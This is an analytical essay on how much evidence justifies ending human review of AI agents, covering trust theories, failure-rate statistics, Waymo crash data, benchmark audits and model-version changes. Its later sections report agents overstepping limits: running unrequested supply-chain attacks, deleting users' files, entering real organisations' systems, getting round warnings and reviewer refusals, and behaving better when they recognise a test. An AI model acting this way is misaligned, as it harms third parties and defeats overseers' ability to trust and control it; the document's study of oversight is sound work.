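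Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, also want researchers to pay less attention to trust. Their reason is that calibrated trust makes sense only for a well-defined problem with a known answer, not that machines lack good will. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees to shelter her from a storm, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool was reliable about distance, but she also needed to ask whether distance was what mattered, and whether to turn back.

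Calibrating trust requires a way to tell which outputs are correct. It also requires the user's goals to stay fixed, and an AI adviser may change them. The company with the online shop can count wrong discounts, but it has no correct answer to check against when deciding whether to redesign the whole shop, so no record, however long, could show that the agent is "95% accurate" at such decisions.

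Benk and Sokol treat accepting AI advice as delegation, one of several ways to handle uncertainty, along with adopting a rule or proceeding in small steps. The company could redesign one page and watch what customers do, without first deciding how much it trusts the agent. This is good advice for open-ended problems but applies less well to the many narrow jobs that companies give to agents. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust works for well-defined problems. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, however sound the process behind it.

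### Two accounts on which people can trust AI

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that one kind of trust is relying on something while no longer asking whether it is reliable. He rejects the idea that trust always concerns good will. A climber trusts her rope in this sense if she stops wondering whether it will hold and climbs. People need this attitude because nobody has time to question everything, but it leaves them very vulnerable. Nguyen thinks people can even feel betrayed by a phone, much as they can by their own memory, because they have made it part of how they think and act.

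This closely matches the decision to stop checking. A user who clicks "don't ask again" stops considering each command, whatever she believes about the agent's motives. Nguyen also describes a kind of gullibility in which people adopt an outside resource too quickly. Altman's two hours with Codex are a fairly good example.

His account also helps to explain the effect of sampling. When the company moves to random checks, a programmer may stop questioning individual repairs, but the company still has someone question the agent's work, which takes less work than checking every repair. In Nguyen's sense, the programmer may trust the agent while her employer does not. Critics can reasonably reply that betrayal by a phone is a metaphor, but his description of trust as not checking does not depend on the metaphor.

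Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) give a more technical account in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On their view, a person trusts an AI system when she believes it will keep a stated commitment, which they call a contract, and accepts that she is vulnerable if it doesn't. The contract can cover accuracy, but also privacy or the fair treatment of groups. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trusting an agent then means trusting it to do something specific, such as leaving prices unchanged, which someone can test.

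Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher could secretly make the system worse and see whether people's trust falls. If it doesn't, something else was causing the trust, such as a confident tone. Jacovi and colleagues also recognise two kinds of trust, one based on understanding how a system reasons and the other on evaluating its behaviour. The engineer who asks for a safety case would want both for a dangerous task, but might accept an evaluation of behaviour alone for writing product descriptions.

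The weak point of the account is the word "contract", since a coding agent cannot make promises the way a builder can. The company that sells or deploys the agent makes the commitment, and the agent only fulfils it or fails to. Ryan could accept this and still say that the customer relies on the agent and trusts the company.

### Who is accountable, and can oversight end?

The two objections lead to much the same practice on accountability. The engineer wants a named person to defend the safety case, and OpenAI's guidelines make a senior leader answerable for it, with consequences for that leader's performance review. The philosopher also wants a person, because a machine cannot answer for anything. Courts, too, look for a person or a company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face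 attack, that the state says show a loss of control.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has safeguards that a third party has approved. He says in his filing that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works", which is the engineer's objection used as a legal argument. If courts accepted that objection alone as grounds for a halt, they would have to halt nearly every large AI model.

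The objections differ more over whether oversight can end. The engineer would let it end for a particular task once the safety case is good enough, but would require it to resume when the stated limits no longer hold. The safety case may never be good enough for the most capable systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so the explanation may get worse just as people need it more.

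The philosopher's objection does not require permanent oversight. People ride in lifts without an attendant, and they need not believe that the lift wishes them well. Baier allows that people can rely on something without trusting it, so a company could leave an agent unsupervised and still say that it does not trust the agent, provided that someone remains responsible for the result. The philosopher might therefore accept something the engineer rejects, such as releasing an agent with a long clean record that nobody can explain.

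The philosophical dispute is partly about which word to use. Ryan would say that the company relies on its agent, and Jacovi and colleagues would say that the company trusts it to keep a contract, but both could read the same pilot results and approve the same release. The word still matters when it changes whom people blame. "We trusted the agent" can make a bad release sound like the agent's fault. "The head of engineering approved releasing description repairs without anyone reading them first, until the next model version" identifies who decided, what they approved and when the approval expires.

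## How much evidence is enough to stop checking?

Before letting an agent's work go out unread, someone has to decide how many good results are enough. A company may need only a few hundred if mistakes would be minor, and it can collect those in weeks, but if a mistake could be disastrous it may need more than anyone could collect in a lifetime.

### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails each case independently with probability p, its chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases right in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 right in a row. A run of 20 correct cases is therefore weak evidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time.

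A long clean record therefore makes high failure rates implausible. The usual cut-off is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has handled n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 3/n of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

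| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, doctors had to review prescription renewals for 250 patients in advance. Even if the system had handled all of them perfectly, its error rate could still have been as high as one patient in 83. Sam Altman's two hours with Codex are even weaker evidence. If the agent ran, say, 100 commands in that time and all were harmless, its rate of harmful commands could still be as high as 3%.

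The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, so the true failure rate may well be much lower. The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock applied the same equation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and they note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components. At that level, 250 clean cases would put the limit at 0.28%.

The n in 3/n must count only cases in which the agent could have made the mistake in question. If just 10 of 250 patients took a drug that was dangerous to combine with the one they wanted to renew, the record contains only 10 tests of whether the system notices such combinations. By the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for small numbers, a system that noticed all 10 could still miss 26% of dangerous combinations.

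A company can also fool itself by testing many agents and keeping the one with the best record. If it gives 250 cases each to 20 agents that all fail 1.2% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a clean record by luck. The company should test the winner on a new set of cases before relying on it.

Most records contain some failures, which raise the limit to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. In the online shop's pilot, a programmer rejected three of 150 repairs to product descriptions. The best estimate of the failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. The company could tolerate a 10% failure rate on that job, so 150 cases were enough.

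### How likely is the next batch to go well?

An upper limit on the failure rate does not give the chance that the next batch of work will be free of mistakes. Calculating that chance requires a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate before seeing any results. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

If the agent's success rate is q, its chance of n successes in a row is q^n. Averaged over every possible value of q between 0 and 1, this comes to 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the average chance of n + m successes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m cases all succeed, given that the first n did:

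(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 250 clean cases, the chance that the next one succeeds is 251/252, or 99.6%. The chance that the next 250 all succeed is 251/501, or about half, and for the next 1,000 it is 20%. A patient who needs one prescription can therefore be fairly confident in a system with this record, but a company that issues 250 a week has about an even chance of at least one mistake in the next week.

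A longer clean record does not improve the odds of repeating it. After 10,000 cases without an error, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be error-free is still only about even.

A different prior can change the result dramatically.

| Belief before the 250 clean cases | Chance that the next 250 are all clean |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, updated on 20 similar cases, two of which failed | 14% |
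| Uniform prior | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100% | 71% |
| Uniform prior, updated on 1,000 similar cases, all clean | 83% |
| An even chance that the agent never fails at this job, and otherwise the uniform prior | 99.8% |

The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic for an agent that many companies already use, because it makes a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% rate. The last row is too optimistic for most AI. It might suit a calculator, but few people would give a language model an even chance of never failing.

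Two sensible people can therefore disagree about whether the same 250 cases are enough to stop checking. Someone who keeps asking for more cases may be moving the threshold unfairly, or may have started from a more pessimistic prior. A good way to find out is to ask which earlier failures she has in mind and why they resemble the present job.

### When does review stop paying for itself?

A company also needs to know what failure rate it can accept. The earlier calculation for the online shop compared the cost of a check with the cost of a failure, but it assumed that the reviewer catches everything. Suppose instead that a review costs r per case and catches a share c of the errors, and that each error that gets through costs L. If the agent fails at rate p, review saves p × c × L per case on average. It pays for itself as long as this is more than r, which means as long as

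p > r/(cL)

If a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and an error costs $2,000, reviewing a case that contains an error saves an average of $1,200. Review therefore saves money only if more than about 0.42% of cases, or one in 240, contain an error. At exactly that rate, releasing the work unread costs an average of $8.33 per case in errors. Reviewing it costs the same, with $5 for the review and $3.33 for the errors the reviewer misses.

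By the rule of three, it takes about 720 cases without an error to show that an agent fails less than once in 240 cases. If an error costs $2 million, the acceptable failure rate falls to one in 240,000, which takes about 720,000 error-free cases to show. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

The company would do better to limit how much an error can cost. If it blocks the agent from approving any discount worth more than $2,000 in total, and the block works, the most expensive error costs $2,000 instead of $2 million, and the company needs a thousandth of the evidence. Limiting what an agent can do is therefore often a quicker way to end review than building a longer record.

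Under the formula, if the reviewer catches only 20% of errors instead of 60%, the threshold rises from 0.42% to 1.25%, so the company should stop reviewing sooner. That may seem wrong, since the agent is no safer, but the company is paying $5 for a check that misses most errors. It might do better to improve the review or to spend the money on ways to undo mistakes.

Demanding 720 clean cases may be too strict. With the uniform prior, the expected failure rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.42% after about 240 cases. A company that only wants to minimise its average costs could stop checking at that point. This is reasonable if errors are small and frequent, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many decisions. The stricter standard makes more sense if one error could ruin the company, or if customers bear the losses.

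Strict tests also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases is four times better than it needs to be, yet it has only a 49% chance of getting through 720 cases without a failure. The company can reduce this problem by running a longer trial and allowing one failure. With about 1,140 cases, the same agent has a 68% chance of passing, and an agent right at the threshold still has only a 5% chance. The company must choose the longer trial beforehand, because extending the trial only after seeing a failure gives bad agents a second chance to pass.

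If the company then checks only a random tenth of the cases, review costs an average of 50 cents per case, but collecting each new set of 720 checked cases takes ten times as long.

### Disasters too rare to test for

Aviation regulators expect a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for software would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers.

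Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also explained why backup programs do not solve the problem. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake on the same difficult input. Showing that the programs fail independently would require observing how often they fail together, which takes the same impossibly long test.

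Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian reasoning. If people know little about a program's reliability beforehand, and it runs for some time without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Other evidence, such as the quality of the programmers' methods and the record of similar products, can add some confidence, but they thought it fell far short of what a one-in-a-billion claim requires.

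Road deaths are much more common than air disasters, but still rare per mile. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe, and how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test would show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
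|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Failure rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Failure rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The 275 million comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The last row is stricter because it requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

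The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because of better vehicles, so a comparison with the rate at the start of a 500-year test would be worthless by the end. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommend adding simulations and other tests, along with pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. They expect uncertainty to remain even with these measures.

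Their numbers are less discouraging for cars that are much safer than people, because a large difference shows up sooner than a small one.

### What Waymo's 270 million miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, has since driven far enough to test their argument. In September 2026, Waymo reported that by the end of June its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

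Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, a difference of 841, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives that difference as 55, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

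Three severe crashes is a small number, but it is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between the fleet and human drivers, if the human benchmark is roughly right. A fleet with a true average of up to 7.8 severe crashes over this distance could have had as few as three through luck, but even 7.8 would be 87% below the human figure.

The benchmark is the weaker part. Waymo calculated it from police records, excluded motorways, and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. On a page with data to December 2025, Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists and that its location adjustments do not account for time of day.

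The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough to report to the police. The rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, but this may be chance because the sample was small.

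Crash counts can mislead without mileage figures. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company was putting more cars on the road, so the increase does not show that its cars had become more dangerous. Many of the crashes happened while the Waymo was stopped.

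Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers struck an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian in Dallas, throwing his body against an empty Waymo.

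The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five cities, which leaves two fatal crashes over the 271 million miles. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used implies about three deaths over that distance. With only two crashes, the true average could be from about 0.2 to 7, so Waymo's cars could be in far fewer fatal crashes than human drivers or more than twice as many. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

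The human rate includes every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Without them, Waymo would have no fatal crashes, and the rule of three would put its rate at no more than 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, warns against mismatched baselines of this kind.

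We can't assume that deaths have fallen by 95% just because severe crashes have. By Waymo's definition, the two fatal crashes should be among the three severe ones. If deaths had also fallen by 95%, we would expect about 0.15 over this distance, and two would be surprising. Head-on crashes are among the most dangerous kinds, and by March 2026 Waymo cars had been in eight in which an airbag went off, compared with 11 for the human benchmark. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

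Waymo has other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars do not speed or drive drunk. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran that study itself, but it is the kind of additional evidence Kalra and Paddock asked for. The combined evidence makes it likely that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers would on the same streets, but the mileage alone does not prove it.

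The record is also evidence against part of Koopman's worry that safer cars might shift the danger onto particular groups. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

### Why succeeding half the time says little about reliance

AI agents have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage, and people often cite METR's time horizons instead, such as its estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people longer. Five hours is roughly the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes the length for 80%.

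METR's estimates from late 2025 show how far apart the two can be. Newer models have longer horizons, but these two illustrate the gap well.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks much better at 50% and slightly worse at 80%. The five-minute difference at 80% is too small to mean much, but a company that chose Opus for its 50% figure could not assume it was also the more reliable model on shorter jobs.

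The middle of such a curve is the easiest part to measure accurately, so 50% is a sensible level for comparing models and tracking progress. The 50% level is also useful to a company that checks all of an agent's work, because an agent that often fails can still save that company time.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for unsupervised reliance. An agent that fails one time in five has a failure rate 48 times the 0.42% at which a $5 review stops paying for itself in the earlier example. Extending METR's curve from the two figures for each model gives an estimated task length for 99% success of about seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

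Those numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they come from extending the curve far beyond the data, and a few faulty test tasks would be enough to distort them. A 50% success rate on five-hour tasks could also mean either that an agent has an even chance on each one, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. In the second case, a company could rely on the agent for the tasks it always completes. The company would have to identify those tasks by keeping its own record for each type of job, because the average does not show which they are.

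### What the calculations assume

These calculations treat cases as independent trials, and often they are not. Suppose the shop's 250 product descriptions use only 25 templates, with ten nearly identical pages for each. An agent that handles one page correctly will almost certainly handle the other nine, so the company has run about 25 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 11% instead of 1.2%.

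Failures can come in clusters because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a supplier starts sending product data in an unfamiliar format, the agent may get hundreds of descriptions wrong in one night. The average cost per case might be what the company expected, but the company would have to pay for all of the errors at once.

The calculations also assume that someone notices every failure. The figure of 720 clean cases is right only if failures come to light in some way other than the review, for instance through customers' complaints. If the company depends on a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, 720 cases with no detected failure are weaker evidence than they seem. The upper limit on the true failure rate becomes 3/(cn). Setting this equal to the threshold r/(cL) gives

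n = 3L/r

The number of cases the company needs before it can stop checking doesn't depend on the share of errors the reviewer catches. A less careful reviewer makes the record less informative, but she also makes review less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $2,000, the company needs 1,200 cases in which the reviewer found nothing wrong. If an error costs $2 million, it needs 1.2 million.

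The reviewer's skill still matters, because it affects how many errors reach customers in the meantime. The company can measure that skill by planting known errors among the agent's work and counting how many she finds. Some failures also take time to appear. A repair that leaves a security hole may look clean for months until someone exploits it, so the company should wait before counting recent cases as successes.

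Finally, the calculations assume a constant failure rate, which requires the system, the work and the surroundings to stay the same. Waymo's total combines all its driverless miles since 2019, across many software versions. The company explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new version. This is a fair compromise, but it means the 95% reduction is an average across past versions and may not hold for the one on the road today.

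A company that uses AI agents may face this problem more often. If the online shop's agent makes 60 repairs a week, the company needs 12 weeks to collect 720. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, the company will never finish the count for any version, and it will have to decide how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.

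## Does a record hold outside the conditions in which it was made?

The company with the online shop built its record with one version of a model, on a few kinds of repair, while a programmer read everything. A record can mislead when a new version replaces the old one, when an agent moves from a test to real work, when people stop watching it, or when it gains access to things it could seriously damage.

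### From a test to the job

Companies often choose a coding agent by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks. One of the most widely used has been SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from public software projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before anyone repaired it. It passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working repairs because they lacked details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name.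 In another case, the tests checked for three repairs when the description asked for one.

Those 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that made every repair correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. OpenAI also found errors that could raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model mentioned that setting and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original repairs or exact details of some problems, which they must have seen in training.

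Overly strict tests therefore lower the score and remembered answers raise it, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. Remembered answers won't help an agent with the shop's private code. The audit also covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was likely to find tests that reject good repairs but would probably miss tests that accept bad ones, which are more dangerous for a company that wants to stop checking.

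The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but then audited that too, and its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Even a sound benchmark usually reports one attempt at each task under fixed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 more thoroughly. The tests included 165 general tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks involving bookings and refunds. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of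 the data, and made the agent's tools fail at random.

Two of their measures are especially useful for judging whether a record will hold in other conditions. One, outcome consistency, equals (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures out of five give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

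This measure separates two kinds of agent that METR's 50% time horizon does not distinguish. An agent that always succeeds at the same half of its tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task scores close to 0 over many attempts.

Robustness is the success rate after a change divided by the rate before it, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75.

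Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose a great deal. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Many were more sensitive to changes in wording, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the general tasks they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. A company therefore cannot count on an agent to refer its wrong answers to a person.

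The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. It also found improvements, including that the newest models broke far fewer rules. But the sensitivity to wording is a problem for any record. If one programmer wrote all the instructions during the shop's pilot, the company doesn't know how the agent will respond to instructions from her colleagues.

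### When the model changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared three OpenAI models on simulated hacking exercises. It recorded how often each completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

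OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests that suggest the opposite of those figures, which on their own make Astra look much less trustworthy than Sol. In one, OpenAI had each model use simulated tools to redo the last stage of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of ability, in which models tried to take over a well-defended simulated company network.

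| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Took over AISI's simulated network | In no run | In every completed run |

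Astra behaved better in the three workplace tests and worse in the hacking exercise, so a company cannot adjust its trust by the same amount for every task when a new version arrives. Part of the increase in attacks may come from skill, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more skilled model would complete more of them even if it were no more willing to attack.

Small changes to a test can affect the results as much as a change of model. In an earlier round described in the system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. The shop could therefore lower its risk by stating plainly what its agent may not touch, but a record made with careful instructions is weak evidence of what the agent will do with vague ones.

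Records of what a model *cannot* do also go out of date quickly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its simulated network, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A safety case based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have stopped applying as soon as its user switched to Astra.

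### Do users start again with each release?

Soon after GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, users complained that it had deleted their files. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac and the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost the live database behind his product.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he said the deletions happened "most commonly" when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes "most commonly" to "almost always",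 which makes the safer settings sound more protective than Sottiaux claimed.

It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos wrote this had "never happened to me before with any other model". His experience is weak evidence that earlier models were safer, because the failure is rare. Suppose an old model deletes a user's files once in 100,000 sessions and a new one does so once in 10,000. Someone with 1,000 sessions on each would most likely lose no files with either, even though the new model is ten times as likely to delete them.

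Similar failures had happened before. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude Code's explanation of how it had deleted most of a user's Mac. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that GPT-5.4 deleted files far outside the user's project in March, also with full access, though nobody seems to have confirmed the account. But the new model may have been worse, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 had reported that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations. OpenAI published no rate for the deletions, so outsiders cannot check its statement that they are extremely rare.

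There is little direct evidence on whether people reconsider how much they trust an agent when its model changes. If they did, they would presumably supervise it more closely for a while after each release. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's longest turns show no sign of this. Other users may have been more careful, but users have little reason to revisit a permission that has caused no trouble, and a new version usually comes with claims that it is better.

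Rebuilding trust from nothing with each new version would be tedious, and one user could never collect enough cases to detect a rare disaster. A company can instead keep a new version in a sandbox for a few weeks and read what other users report. The deletions, for example, became known within days of the launch. This only works if other people install it first, preferably with their data backed up.

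### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that an AI model identifies a situation as a test, or as a likely test. The model can then behave differently, much as people behave better when an inspector is in the room. If it does, its test record may be a poor guide to how it acts at work.

In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not think it is being tested.

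Newer models often mention that they may be under evaluation. Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra, and the system card reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of these two settings. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that, because Astra showed such high awareness of being evaluated, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned.

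If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. If it recognised half of them as tests and would have passed those regardless, only the other 500 count, and the limit rises to 0.6%. The adjustment is small, but it requires knowing which tests the model recognised. OpenAI can count only the cases where a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, and it found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning.

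In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that voiced suspicion does not explain Astra's better behaviour on these tasks, but it cannot rule out suspicion that Astra left unstated in its reasoning.

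Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra frequently considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it was rightly sure that the targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much less alarming. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks only when it believes the targets are fake is still unsafe, because it could mistake real targets for fake ones.

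Records from ordinary work are less exposed to this problem. Only 0.76% of the original Codex tasks, which came from real use of several models, showed evaluation awareness. The shop's pilot has the same advantage, because the agent is doing real repairs. To keep that advantage after moving to random checks, the company shouldn't let the agent know which repairs a programmer will read.

### When real systems are within reach

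In 2026, several agents under test accessed real systems without authorisation. OpenAI says that models it tested in July with reduced safeguards gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics site.

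AISI, an independent tester, had the same trouble when it ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, which Willison found somewhat surprising. OpenAI says the instructions named the simulated networks as the targets and listed several systems as out of scope.

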